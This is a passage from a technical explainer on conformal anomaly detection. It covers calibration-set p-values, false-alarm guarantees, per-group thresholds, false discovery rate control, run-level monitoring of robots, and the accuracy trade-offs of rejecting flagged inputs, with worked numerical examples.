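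### Ranking a new input among clean ones

The alternative needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The engineer sets aside n clean inputs as a calibration set and fits the score on other data. Once the means, the covariance and all settings are final, the engineer computes the scores of the calibration inputs and stores them. For each new input x, the screen computes

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s(x)) / (n + 1)

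and flags x if p(x) is at most α. This number is the conformal p-value, and a small value means that few clean inputs score as high. Suppose n = 999 and α = 5%. An input with 30 calibration scores at or above its own has a p-value of 31 / 1,000 = 0.031, so the screen flags it. An input with 80 such scores has a p-value of 0.081 and passes.

The rule is equivalent to a score threshold. Let l be α(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number. The screen flags every input that scores above the l-th highest calibration score, which is the 50th highest in this example.

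The added ones in the formula count the new input as a member of the group. Without them, a screen with n = 100 and α = 1% would flag any input with at most one calibration score at or above its own. A clean input has a 2 / 101 = 2.0% chance of ranking that high, about twice the target. With the added ones, the screen flags an input only if its score is higher than all 100 calibration scores, and the chance of this for a clean input is 1 / 101, just under 1%.

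The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so a screen set to a 1% false-alarm rate never flags anything with fewer than 99 calibration inputs. Rounding also lowers the actual rate noticeably when n is small. With 150 calibration inputs and α = 1%, α(n + 1) = 1.51 rounds down to l = 1, and the actual rate averages 1 / 151 = 0.66%, below the 1% the operator chose. Choosing n so that α(n + 1) is a whole number, such as 99, 199 or 999 for α = 1%, avoids the rounding.

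The method works with any anomaly score, including the nearest-neighbour and relative Mahalanobis scores. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes software that can also calibrate a detector already in use, given clean inputs that were not used to fit it. The quality of the score affects only how many bad inputs the detector misses. Even random scores would give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but they would catch only 5% of the bad inputs.

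In Bahi and Masrur's power-grid study, conformal thresholds came much closer to their target false-alarm rates than the chi-squared threshold did. For targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the conformal thresholds produced false-alarm rates of 1.17%, 5.07% and 9.96% during periods without injected faults.

### Why the rate is at most α

The proof assumes that the n calibration inputs and the new clean input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Since the scoring function was final before anyone computed the calibration scores, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.

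Each score's rank is the number of scores in the group that are at least as large, including itself. The new input's p-value is its rank divided by n + 1, so the screen flags it exactly when its rank is l or less.

At most l of the n + 1 scores can have a rank of l or less. All the scores with such a rank are at least as large as the smallest of them, so the smallest one's rank is at least the number of these scores. That rank is also at most l, so there are at most l of these scores. By exchangeability, the new input's score is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the probability that its rank is l or less is at most l / (n + 1), which is at most α.

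The argument holds even when some scores are equal, and *When Identical Rows Disagree* (2026) relies on this to test data that contains exact duplicates. If no two scores are equal, the probability is exactly l / (n + 1). The proof fails if the calibration inputs were used to fit the score, because the new input is then no longer equally likely to take each rank.

### What "on average" leaves out

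The probability in the proof is taken over two random draws, the calibration set and the new input. An operator usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of inputs. If the calibration set contains unusually few high scores, the threshold is too low and every later clean input is more likely to trigger a false alarm. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee holds on average over many users with different calibration sets, but may not hold for a particular user.

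If the scores are continuous and the calibration inputs are independent, the distribution of the true false-alarm rate for a single calibration set is known exactly. For each calibration score, the share of all clean inputs that score above it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and these shares are independent. The threshold is the l-th highest calibration score, so the true false-alarm rate is the l-th smallest of the n shares, which follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution. Its mean is l / (n + 1), as in the proof.

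For α = 1% and n = 99, l is 1 and the threshold is the highest calibration score. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 2% only if none of the 99 calibration inputs comes from the top 2% of clean scores, which has probability 0.98⁹⁹ = 13.5%. The table gives the spread for larger calibration sets at α = 1%.

| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that it exceeds 2% | Rate exceeded by one calibration set in ten |
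|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.99 points | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 999 | 0.31 points | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 9,999 | 0.10 points | below 0.01% | 1.1% |

With n calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the standard deviation of the actual rate, as a fraction of the target, is roughly 1 / √(nα). Halving it takes four times as many calibration inputs, and a lower target needs more inputs for the same relative precision. With 999 inputs, the standard deviation is about 31% of the target at α = 1% and 14% at α = 5%.

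Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the Beta result on photographs of house numbers. They split about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for α = 10%, and measured the actual false-alarm rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

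### Guaranteeing the rate for one calibration set

An operator who wants more than a guarantee on the average false-alarm rate can use a stricter threshold. If α is fixed in advance, the operator chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the true rate exceeds α, and sets the threshold using the largest l for which a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) variable exceeds α with probability at most δ.

With n = 999, α = 1% and δ = 10%, l falls from 10 to 6, so the threshold moves from the 10th highest calibration score to the 6th highest, and the average false-alarm rate falls to 0.6%. For the invented screen with a mean score of 10 for clean photographs and 13 for inked ones, this lowers the detection rate from 63% to 60%. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of calibration inputs, because even the highest calibration score meets it as a threshold only if (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ. For δ = 10%, the minimum is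 230 inputs at α = 1% and 45 at α = 5%.

Bates and colleagues provide a correction that holds for every α at once, which suits an operator who wants to choose the threshold after seeing the results or use the p-values in further tests. They find limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, if n numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and sorted in increasing order, all n stay below their respective limits with probability at least 1 − δ. The corrected screen replaces a p-value of i / (n + 1) with bᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, flagging inputs with a corrected p-value of at most α gives a true false-alarm rate of at most α, whatever α the operator picks.

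For n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, their correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A simpler correction, which adds the same constant to every p-value, would raise the smallest one to about 0.04, so a screen set to 1% would never flag anything. With their correction, a screen set to 1% uses the 4th highest calibration score as its threshold, has an average false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and detects 57% of the inked photographs. An operator who has already settled on 1% would do better with the correction for a single α, which raises detection to 60%.

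The loss in detection depends heavily on how well the score separates bad inputs from clean ones. Bates and colleagues compared detection with and without the correction on several public data sets, in tests that screened many inputs at once. With the correction, detection fell from 98.1% to 98.0% on space shuttle readings, from 67.9% to 61.1% on credit-card fraud, and from 41.7% to 9.6% on handwritten digits.

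The same uncertainty affects published comparisons of scores, because researchers estimate false-alarm rates from a limited number of clean test images. Novello and colleagues corrected the AUROCs of 18 detection methods so that, with 99% confidence, they did not underestimate the false-alarm rates. Most AUROCs fell by one to two points, which is often more than the difference between competing methods.

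### When clean inputs are scarce

Each clean input used for calibration leaves one fewer for fitting the score. A clinic with 300 clean photographs could fit a nearest-neighbour score on 150 and calibrate it on the other 150, but the score would then have only a small reference set, and no p-value could be below 1 / 151.

Cross-validation uses the photographs more efficiently. The clinic divides them into ten groups of 30, fits the score on nine groups and scores the tenth, and repeats this until every photograph has a score from a fit that excluded it. That gives 300 calibration scores and a smallest possible p-value of 1 / 301. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that such methods take more computation and that their guarantees are not equivalent to the exact guarantee for a separate calibration set. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) reports that these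 methods detect more anomalies than a simple split, mainly when data are scarce. With plenty of clean data, the simple split is the better choice because the proof applies to it without further conditions.

Software can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and compute p-values from it. These p-values can be smaller than 1 / (n + 1), but they depend on the curve being accurate in the tail, where there are hardly any data. This is the same problem as with the chi-squared cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is not guaranteed.

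### Separate thresholds for classes and sites

A single threshold controls the false-alarm rate over all clean inputs, but the rate can vary widely between groups. Suppose 90% of a company's clean photographs come from a site where clean scores have mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The other 10% come from a site with an older camera, where the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is also 1. The threshold that flags 5% of all clean photographs is 11.84. It flags 3.3% of the clean photographs from the first site and 20% of those from the second, so the second site gets 40% of the false alarms.

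The imbalance can be larger in practice. Bahi and Masrur's power-grid data contained six types of messages, such as load forecasts and voltage estimates. With one threshold for all six, the overall false-alarm rate was exactly the 5% target, but the rates for individual types ranged from 0.6% to 26.0%. With a separate threshold for each type, the rates ranged from 4.8% to 7.7%.

Mondrian calibration, the procedure for setting separate thresholds, works as before, except that the screen compares each new input only with calibration inputs from its own group. The proof then applies within each group. This requires knowing the new input's group, which is easy when the groups are sites or cameras. The true class is unknown, so the engineer has to group both new and calibration inputs by the class that the classifier predicts. The guarantee then covers clean inputs that the classifier labels "melanoma",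 some of which may be moles.

Equalising false-alarm rates can make the miss rates less equal. In the two-site example, the second site's own threshold is 12.64 instead of 11.84, so any damaged photograph from that site with a score in between now passes. The operator has to decide which error rate is more important to equalise.

Separate thresholds also need far more data, because every group needs a full calibration set. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a target of 1% takes at least 99 clean images per class, or 99,000 in total, and the 50 validation images per class would not be enough to flag anything. Even with 99 images per group, each group has a 13.5% chance of a true false-alarm rate above 2%, so among ten groups the chance that at least one exceeds 2% is 77%. Most operators are better off with a few large groups that differ clearly in their scores, such as sites or camera models,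 than with hundreds of small ones.

*Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) avoids fixed groups by giving each calibration input a weight that shrinks with its distance from a point drawn at random near the new input. The random draw keeps the average false-alarm rate at α, but it also means that the same photograph may pass on one run and be flagged on the next. The bandwidth controls how quickly the weights shrink. A small bandwidth makes the comparison more local but leaves few calibration inputs with much weight. The data needed rises steeply with the number of measurements that define distance, so the method works much better with a few quantities, such as image brightness and patient age, than with 512 features. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the rate exactly for every kind of input from a finite calibration set.

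### Mistakes in the calibration data

The engineer can test a finished screen on fresh clean inputs checked by hand. Their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are small, the threshold is too low and the screen raises too many false alarms. If too few are small, the threshold is too high and the screen misses bad inputs it could have caught. The number of alarms also varies considerably by chance. A screen with 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1% should flag about 10 of 1,000 fresh clean inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 14 alarms would be unremarkable.

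*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applied this check to particle-collision data, using calibration events from a range of masses next to the one under study. Ordinary events had a mean anomaly score of 0.283 in the calibration range and 0.292 in the range under study, and this small difference made the p-values visibly uneven. The check can expose any break in exchangeability, including a change in the clean inputs after calibration.

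**Reused training data.** If the calibration inputs also helped to fit the score, their scores are too low and fresh clean inputs get too many small p-values. In the extreme case, the score is the distance to the nearest neighbour (k = 1) and the calibration images are also in the stored reference set. Each is then its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so the threshold is zero and the screen flags every new image that isn't an exact copy. Calibrating on images used to train the classifier can cause a milder version of the problem, because training may have pulled their features towards the class means. Choosing k or the layer using the calibration scores also breaks the rule that the score must be final before calibration.

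Near-duplicates, such as consecutive video frames or several photographs of the same mole, are not independent. If one photograph of a mole is in the reference set and another is in the calibration set, the calibration score is too low, as it is with reused data. Randomly splitting the collection into calibration and test images hides this error because the test images also have near-duplicates in the reference set. The excess false alarms appear only when the engineer tests on new patients or days.

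Duplicates within the calibration set cause a different problem. Suppose 999 calibration photographs show 111 moles, with nine photographs of each mole that all have the same score. For α = 1%, the threshold is the 10th highest score, which belongs to the mole with the second-highest score. A new mole has a 2 / 112 = 1.8% chance of scoring above it. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 2% is 35%, compared with 0.5% for 999 independent photographs.

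Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, used a robot to film gauges in offices and industrial sites. They reduced each ten-second video to its highest score so that its frames would not count as separate evidence. That left 45 calibration scores for successful inspections and 37 for known types of failure. With so few scores, a conformal p-value can't be lower than about 2%. Bahi and Masrur, who had measurements every 15 minutes, left unused days between their training and calibration periods so that neighbouring measurements would not end up in both.

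**Bad inputs in the calibration set.** Unnoticed damaged photographs usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold. The false-alarm rate on inputs known to be clean then falls below the target, which is easy to mistake for good performance. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured this effect with a nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10 and a target of 1%. When 5% of the calibration images came from other collections, the false-alarm rate was 0.4%, and the screen would have detected about twice as many of the foreign images with a clean calibration set.

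Deleting the highest calibration scores without checking the images raises the false-alarm rate, because some of those scores belong to unusual but clean images. When Bashari and colleagues deleted the top 5%, the rate rose to 3.6%. When they instead checked the labels of the 50 highest-scoring images and removed only the foreign ones, the rate was 0.8%, and detection was 1.8 times as high as with the contaminated set. Checking 50 randomly chosen images and calibrating on the clean ones was useless at this target, because 50 scores are too few to give a p-value as low as 1%.

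## How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 5% means that the screen flags 5% of clean inputs, not that 5% of its alarms are false. When nearly all inputs are clean, even that small share of them can outnumber the corrupted inputs.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a screen examines 100,000 photographs, 1,000 of which are corrupted. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, it flags 800 corrupted photographs and 4,950 clean ones, so only 14% of its alarms are real. Raising the threshold might lower the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 60%. The screen would then flag 600 corrupted photographs and 990 clean ones, so 38% of its alarms would be real, but it would miss 200 more corrupted photographs.

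If π is the share of inputs that are corrupted, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This share is also known as the precision. The ratio of real to false alarms is π / (1 − π) multiplied by d / f. The first factor is outside the screen's control, and it changes the result enormously:

| Share of inputs corrupted | Real alarms at f = 5%, d = 80% | Real alarms at f = 1%, d = 60% |
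|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 87% |
| 1% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 5.7% |

When corruption is rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. In the first example, raising detection from 80% to 100% would increase the share of real alarms from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% while keeping detection at 80% would increase it to 45%. Detection can improve by a factor of 1.25 at most, but the false-alarm rate can in principle fall by any factor. For nine in ten alarms to be real at 80% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, and setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires more than 1,100 calibration inputs.

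A test set with equal numbers of good and bad inputs hides how many alarms will be false when bad inputs are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images and calculated their precision, the share of alarms that are real, for a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. Precision was 57% for one detector and 13% for an ensemble of several, whose false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. By the same formula, their precision on a balanced test set would be 99% and 94%, so the two would look almost equally good.

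### Several tests on one input

False alarms also add up when a screen runs more than one test per input, such as one on each of 16 regions of a photograph. If the tests are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, a clean photograph has a 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85% chance of passing all of them, so about 15% of clean photographs get at least one false alarm.

Tests on the same photograph are rarely independent. If all 16 always agreed, the overall false alarm rate would stay at 1%, and under any form of dependence it is at most 16%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which sets each test's rate to 1% / 16 = 0.0625% and so keeps the overall rate at or below 1% however the tests are related. With conformal p-values, this requires at least 1,599 calibration inputs. If the 16 scores are on comparable scales, the engineer can instead use the highest as the photograph's anomaly score and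 calibrate that. A 1% threshold then needs only 99 calibration photographs, and it accounts for the dependence between regions because the calibration photographs have it too.

### One guarantee for a whole run

A robot that checks itself at every step of a task faces the same problem over time. At a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a successful run of 200 independent steps would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Successive steps resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but the per-step rate alone isn't enough to calculate it. An operator who has to stop and inspect the robot after an alarm needs to know the chance that a successful run triggers any alarm.

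Researchers in robotics obtain that guarantee by calibrating on whole runs. The screen in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the anomaly score over time, takes the highest value in each run, and sets the threshold from those values in normal runs. A new run triggers an alarm at some step exactly when its highest smoothed score exceeds the threshold, so the rank argument for a single input applies to the run as a whole. The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, but not the steps within them.

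Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, used a running total in place of the maximum. The robots in his experiments plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. His score adds up how much the overlapping parts differ over the run. Because the total never falls, its final value is also its highest. Agia set the threshold from the final totals of successful runs and proved that the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run is at most the chosen rate.

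A single threshold has to be higher than the scores a normal run reaches at its noisiest. If the score is usually about 2 while the arm moves and 8 while it grips, a threshold above 8 misses a worrying score of 6 during movement. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes the maximum-score approach as simple but conservative. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead uses a threshold that changes over the run. It computes the average score at each step from one group of successful runs, then uses a second group to find the largest amount by which each run's score exceeds that average. It sets the margin from these largest deviations, one per run, so the guarantee still covers the whole run.

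A guarantee that covers a whole run uses one calibration score per run, so 50 runs of 200 steps supply 50 scores, not 10,000. With so few scores, small shortcuts in setting the threshold matter. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets a similar time-varying threshold from the plain quantile of the calibration scores, without the correction that counts the new run as one of the group, and treats the resulting false-alarm rate as approximate. With 20 calibration runs and a 5% target, omitting the correction nearly doubles the false-alarm rate.

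For streams with no end, such as a surveillance camera's, Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow while the stream stays clean. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 on a clean stream is at most 1%, however long the stream lasts. This bound requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, which p-values from one fixed calibration set generally are not. An alarm also applies to the stream as a whole and doesn't identify the bad inputs.

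### Controlling the share of false alarms

An operator who checks flagged photographs by hand may accept some false alarms if most alarms are real. Calculating precision, the share of alarms that are real, requires the share of corrupted inputs, which is usually unknown. The operator can still estimate an upper limit on the share of alarms that are false. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 100,000 photographs produce at most 5,000 false alarms on average. If the screen flags 5,750 photographs, at most about 87% of the alarms (5,000 / 5,750) are false.

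The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses this estimate to choose the threshold. It controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false, where a batch with no alarms counts as zero. The operator picks a target FDR q, collects a batch of m inputs and sorts their p-values from smallest to largest. The procedure finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most qk / m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

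The table below shows a batch of ten inputs with q = 10%. For a threshold set at each row's p-value, the last column gives the number of false alarms expected if all ten inputs were clean, divided by the actual number of alarms.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit, qk / m | Expected false alarms / alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | 10% |
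| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.074 | 0.06 | 12% |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 30% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 44% |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 91% |

The fifth-ranked p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags five inputs. It flags the third even though that input's p-value is above its limit. Testing every input separately at 10% would flag six, and the Bonferroni correction would flag only one.

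If m₀ of the m inputs are clean, the FDR is at most q × m₀ / m, so the procedure is stricter than necessary when many inputs are bad. Storey's correction estimates the clean share from the large p-values, most of which belong to clean inputs. In the example, two p-values exceed 0.5, so the estimate is (1 + 2) / (10 × 0.5) = 60%. Running the procedure at 10% / 0.6 = 16.7% flags the sixth input as well. The correction makes almost no difference when only 1% of inputs are corrupted.

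The procedure can't screen any input until the whole batch has arrived, so it suits a clinic that reviews the day's photographs in the evening but not a robot that must act at once. Other versions screen inputs one by one as they arrive, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these versions are more conservative because they can't use later p-values.

### Why a shared calibration set does no harm here

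Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent p-values. Conformal p-values from one calibration set are dependent, because unusually low calibration scores make every p-value in the batch smaller. Bates and colleagues proved that if the clean inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data, their p-values have a specific kind of positive dependence, in which a larger p-value for one clean input makes larger p-values for the others more likely. Benjamini and Yekutieli had shown in 2001 that the procedure still works under this kind of dependence.

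The proof shows why the direction of the dependence matters. Let R be the number of inputs flagged and t_k = qk / m the limit at rank k. When R = k, a clean input i is among the alarms exactly if its p-value p_i is at most t_k, and it then accounts for 1 / k of them. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore the sum over k of P(p_i ≤ t_k and R = k) / k. The chance that p_i ≤ t_k is at most qk / m, so the contribution is at most

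(q / m) × the sum over k of P(R = k | p_i ≤ t_k)

Each term in the sum equals P(R ≤ k | p_i ≤ t_k) − P(R ≤ k − 1 | p_i ≤ t_k). Tightening the condition in the subtracted part to p_i ≤ t_(k−1) can only increase the sum, because a smaller p_i goes with smaller p-values elsewhere and so with more alarms, which makes R ≤ k − 1 less likely. Neighbouring terms then cancel, leaving at most 1. Each clean input therefore contributes at most q / m, and the m₀ clean inputs together contribute at most q × m₀ / m.

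If the dependence were negative, the replacement could lower the sum and the argument would fail. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that the guarantee can also fail when the screen weights its calibration inputs to match changed conditions, because weighted p-values may not be positively dependent.

### When the calibration set is too small

With 999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 with q = 10%, the limit at rank k is k / 100,000, which first reaches 0.001 at k = 100. The procedure therefore flags either nothing or at least 100 inputs. In general, with n calibration inputs and a batch of m, the smallest nonzero number it can flag is m / (q(n + 1)), rounded up.

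When corruption is rare, this often prevents the procedure from flagging anything. Suppose the invented screen for inked photographs examines 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are inked. On average, about 55 score above all 999 calibration inputs, so the procedure almost always flags nothing, even though about 45 of those 55 are inked. With 9,999 calibration inputs, the minimum needed to flag any drops to 10, and the procedure would typically flag around 45 inked photographs and 5 clean ones.

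In *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, Deng and Fu (2026) studied a method that removes the lower limit on conformal p-values. When no scores are tied, the method replaces the 1 added to the p-value's numerator with a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each input. The p-value can then be arbitrarily small, and Deng and Fu proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR.

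Randomising does not replace calibration data, however. By their formulas, if 55 photographs in the example score above the whole calibration set, the randomised procedure has a 55% chance of flagging anything and flags only two or three photographs on average. Chance also decides which of the 55 it flags. Giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scores removes the FDR guarantee. In two simulations with a 5% target, 19 calibration inputs and 1,000 tests, this raised the FDR to 31% and 36%.

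### What an average share can hide

Most alarms can be false even when the FDR is low, because a batch without alarms counts as having a false share of zero. Suppose an operator screens 100 small batches, of which 90 are entirely clean and 10 contain one inked photograph each. At q = 10%, the procedure might raise one false alarm in each of 9 clean batches and catch the inked photograph in 5 of the others. The false share then averages 9% over the 100 batches, which is within the 10% limit, but 9 of the 14 alarms are false.

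The power-grid study by Bahi and Masrur shows a similar gap. They applied the procedure to all the messages at each 15-minute step, with a target FDR of 10%. The FDR was 10.7% at steps without injected faults, 46.8% at steps with them and 18.1% overall. At steps where the screen flagged anything, an average of 85% of the flagged values were false alarms, which implies that it flagged something at only about a fifth of the steps. Part of the excess came from the faults themselves. A wrong value from one agent made correct values elsewhere in the grid look inconsistent, so these were no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, and their false-alarm rate was 16.7% against a target of 5%. In a separate comparison, Benjamini-Hochberg still did far better than testing each value on its own at 10%, with an FDR of 19.0% against 98.4%.

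The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues tested how the FDR varied from one calibration set to another on seven public data sets, using Storey's correction and a target of 20%. The average FDR never exceeded 20.2%, but in the worst tenth of calibration sets it was at least 26.6% on handwritten digits and 29.7% on forest-cover records. With their correction for a single calibration set, those figures fell to 17.3% and 14.8%.

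Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the false share in the batch at hand. The joint distribution of clean conformal p-values is the same for every data set and every score, as long as there are no ties, so a computer can simulate it with random numbers. The simulation gives a limit on the number of clean p-values below each threshold, and with 90% probability, for example, all the limits hold at once. If the limit at some threshold is 9 and the screen flags 50 inputs there, at most 18% of those alarms are false. Because the limits hold together, the operator may look at the results before choosing a threshold. With Benjamini-Hochberg, raising q from 5% to 10% because the first attempt found too little invalidates the guarantee.

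Another extension uses knowledge of where bad inputs tend to occur, such as a particular camera or time of day. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, divide each p-value by a weight that is larger where outliers seem common. To control the error rate, they pair every test input with a clean "mirror" input that gets the same weight. A clean test input and its mirror are equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value, so the method estimates the number of false alarms below a threshold by counting the mirrors below it that have smaller weighted p-values than their test inputs. The estimate adds one to this count, so a 10% error-rate target requires at least ten alarms. The method can find more outliers when they cluster, but a batch of 10,000 needs 10,000 clean mirror inputs in addition to the calibration set.

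### Testing a whole batch at once

Sometimes the operator only wants to know whether a batch contains any bad input, for instance to decide whether to inspect a camera. Fisher's sum of −2 ln p can combine the p-values of the m inputs in a batch, just as it can combine those of several layers. The test raises an alarm if the sum is too large for a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, so many slightly unusual inputs can trigger an alarm even if none stands out individually.

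Bates and colleagues showed that a shared calibration set makes this test unreliable. The correlation between the terms −2 ln p for any two clean inputs is only 1 / (n + 2), but a large batch has so many pairs that the correlations add up. With n = 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of m = 3,000, the sum has mean 6,000. If the p-values were independent, its standard deviation would be 110, and the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate would be about 6,180. The correlations multiply the variance by about 1 + m / n = 4, so the true standard deviation is 219. The threshold is therefore only 0.82 standard deviations above the mean, and an entirely clean batch exceeds it 20.5% of the time.

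That figure is an average over calibration sets. For one calibration set in ten, the false-alarm rate is at least 71.7%, so the operator might see alarms on most clean batches and suspect that the camera is faulty. Smaller batches reduce the problem. When the batch is a tenth the size of the calibration set, the same formula gives an average rate of 5.8%.

The average false-alarm rate is easy to correct. Bates and colleagues divide the sum's deviation from its mean by √(1 + m / n), which is 2 in this example, before comparing it with the threshold. An operator who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can instead combine p-values corrected for a single calibration set. This lowered the detection rate for batches containing outliers from 98.1% to 97.3% on credit-card data and from 59.9% to 33.4% on mammography data.

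## Rejecting flagged inputs: what happens to accuracy

An operator who rejects every flagged input gives up some right answers to avoid some wrong ones. Coverage measures the share of all inputs that pass the screen and get an answer from the classifier, and accepted accuracy measures how often those answers are right. Researchers call a classifier that can withhold its answer a selective classifier.

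### Fewer errors, but also fewer right answers

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 9,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted. The classifier gets 90% of the clean inputs right and 50% of the corrupted ones. The screen flags 5% of the clean inputs and 60% of the corrupted ones. Within each group, it is equally likely to flag an input whether the classifier is right or wrong.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
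|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, passed | 7,695 | 855 | 8,550 |
| Clean, flagged | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Corrupted, passed | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Corrupted, flagged | 300 | 300 | 600 |

Without the screen, the classifier answers 8,600 of 10,000 inputs correctly, an accuracy of 86.0%. The screen accepts 8,950 inputs (89.5% coverage), and the classifier answers 7,895 of them correctly, so accuracy on accepted inputs is 88.2%. But the classifier would have answered 705 of the 1,050 rejected inputs correctly, so the operator loses about two right answers for every error avoided.

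Rejection alone cannot increase the number of correct answers. It raises accuracy on accepted inputs only if the classifier does worse on flagged inputs than on inputs overall, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on accepted and flagged inputs. Here the classifier is right on 67% of the flagged inputs. If it got 90% of the corrupted inputs right too, the screen would still reject 1,050 inputs, and accuracy on accepted inputs would stay at 90%. The gain also almost disappears when corruption is rare, because most alarms are then false. With only 100 corrupted inputs in 10,000, accuracy would rise from 89.6% on all inputs to 89.8% on accepted ones.

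### Chow's rule

Whether the exchange pays depends on what errors and rejections cost. Let an error cost e, a rejection r and a right answer nothing. If the classifier's answer to an input is right with probability q, using the answer costs (1 − q)e on average, and rejecting the input costs r. Rejection is cheaper when

q < 1 − r / e

This is Chow's rule. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, credit Chow with deriving the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections. The cost r has to include everything the user loses when the classifier withholds an answer, such as a delay or a second visit to the clinic.

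Rejecting all 1,050 flagged inputs costs 1,050r and avoids 345 errors, which would have cost 345e. The screen is therefore worth using when r / e is below 345 / 1,050, or about 33%. The operator saves the equivalent of 240 errors if retaking a photograph costs a tenth as much as a wrong diagnosis, but loses the equivalent of 180 if it costs half as much.

The 33% error rate on flagged inputs is an average over corrupted inputs, which the classifier gets wrong 50% of the time, and clean ones, which it gets wrong only 10% of the time. If a rejection counts as 20% of an error, rejecting the corrupted inputs reduces the total by the equivalent of 180 errors, and rejecting the clean ones increases it by 45. A score that identified likely errors directly would avoid some of that increase.

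### The gap between real and ideal selective classifiers

An ideal selective classifier would reject every wrong answer before rejecting any right one. If its accuracy on all inputs were a, its accuracy on accepted inputs at coverage c would be 100% if c is at most a, and a / c otherwise. In the example, that is 0.86 / 0.895 = 96.1%, which is 7.9 points higher than the screen achieves.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, derive an upper limit on this gap with five terms:

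- **Label noise.** Some inputs are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would often be wrong.
- **A limited classifier.** The network makes mistakes that a better one would avoid.
- **Ranking error.** The score puts inputs in the wrong order, so the system rejects some likely right answers and accepts some likely wrong ones.
- **Sampling noise.** The test set used to measure accuracy is finite.
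- **Training and shift.** The last term covers imperfect training and changes in the inputs after testing.

A better screen for the same classifier directly reduces only one term, the ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot measure it by comparing the inputs the screen accepts with an equal number on which the classifier is most likely to be right. The ranking error is the difference between the two groups' average probability of a right answer. Suppose every clean input in the example has a 90% chance of a right answer and every corrupted one a 50% chance. With the best ranking, the screen rejects all 1,000 corrupted inputs and 50 clean ones, and accuracy on the accepted inputs is 90.0%. Ranking error then accounts for 1.8 of the 7.9 points. No screen could recover the other 6.1 without a better classifier or more informative inputs.

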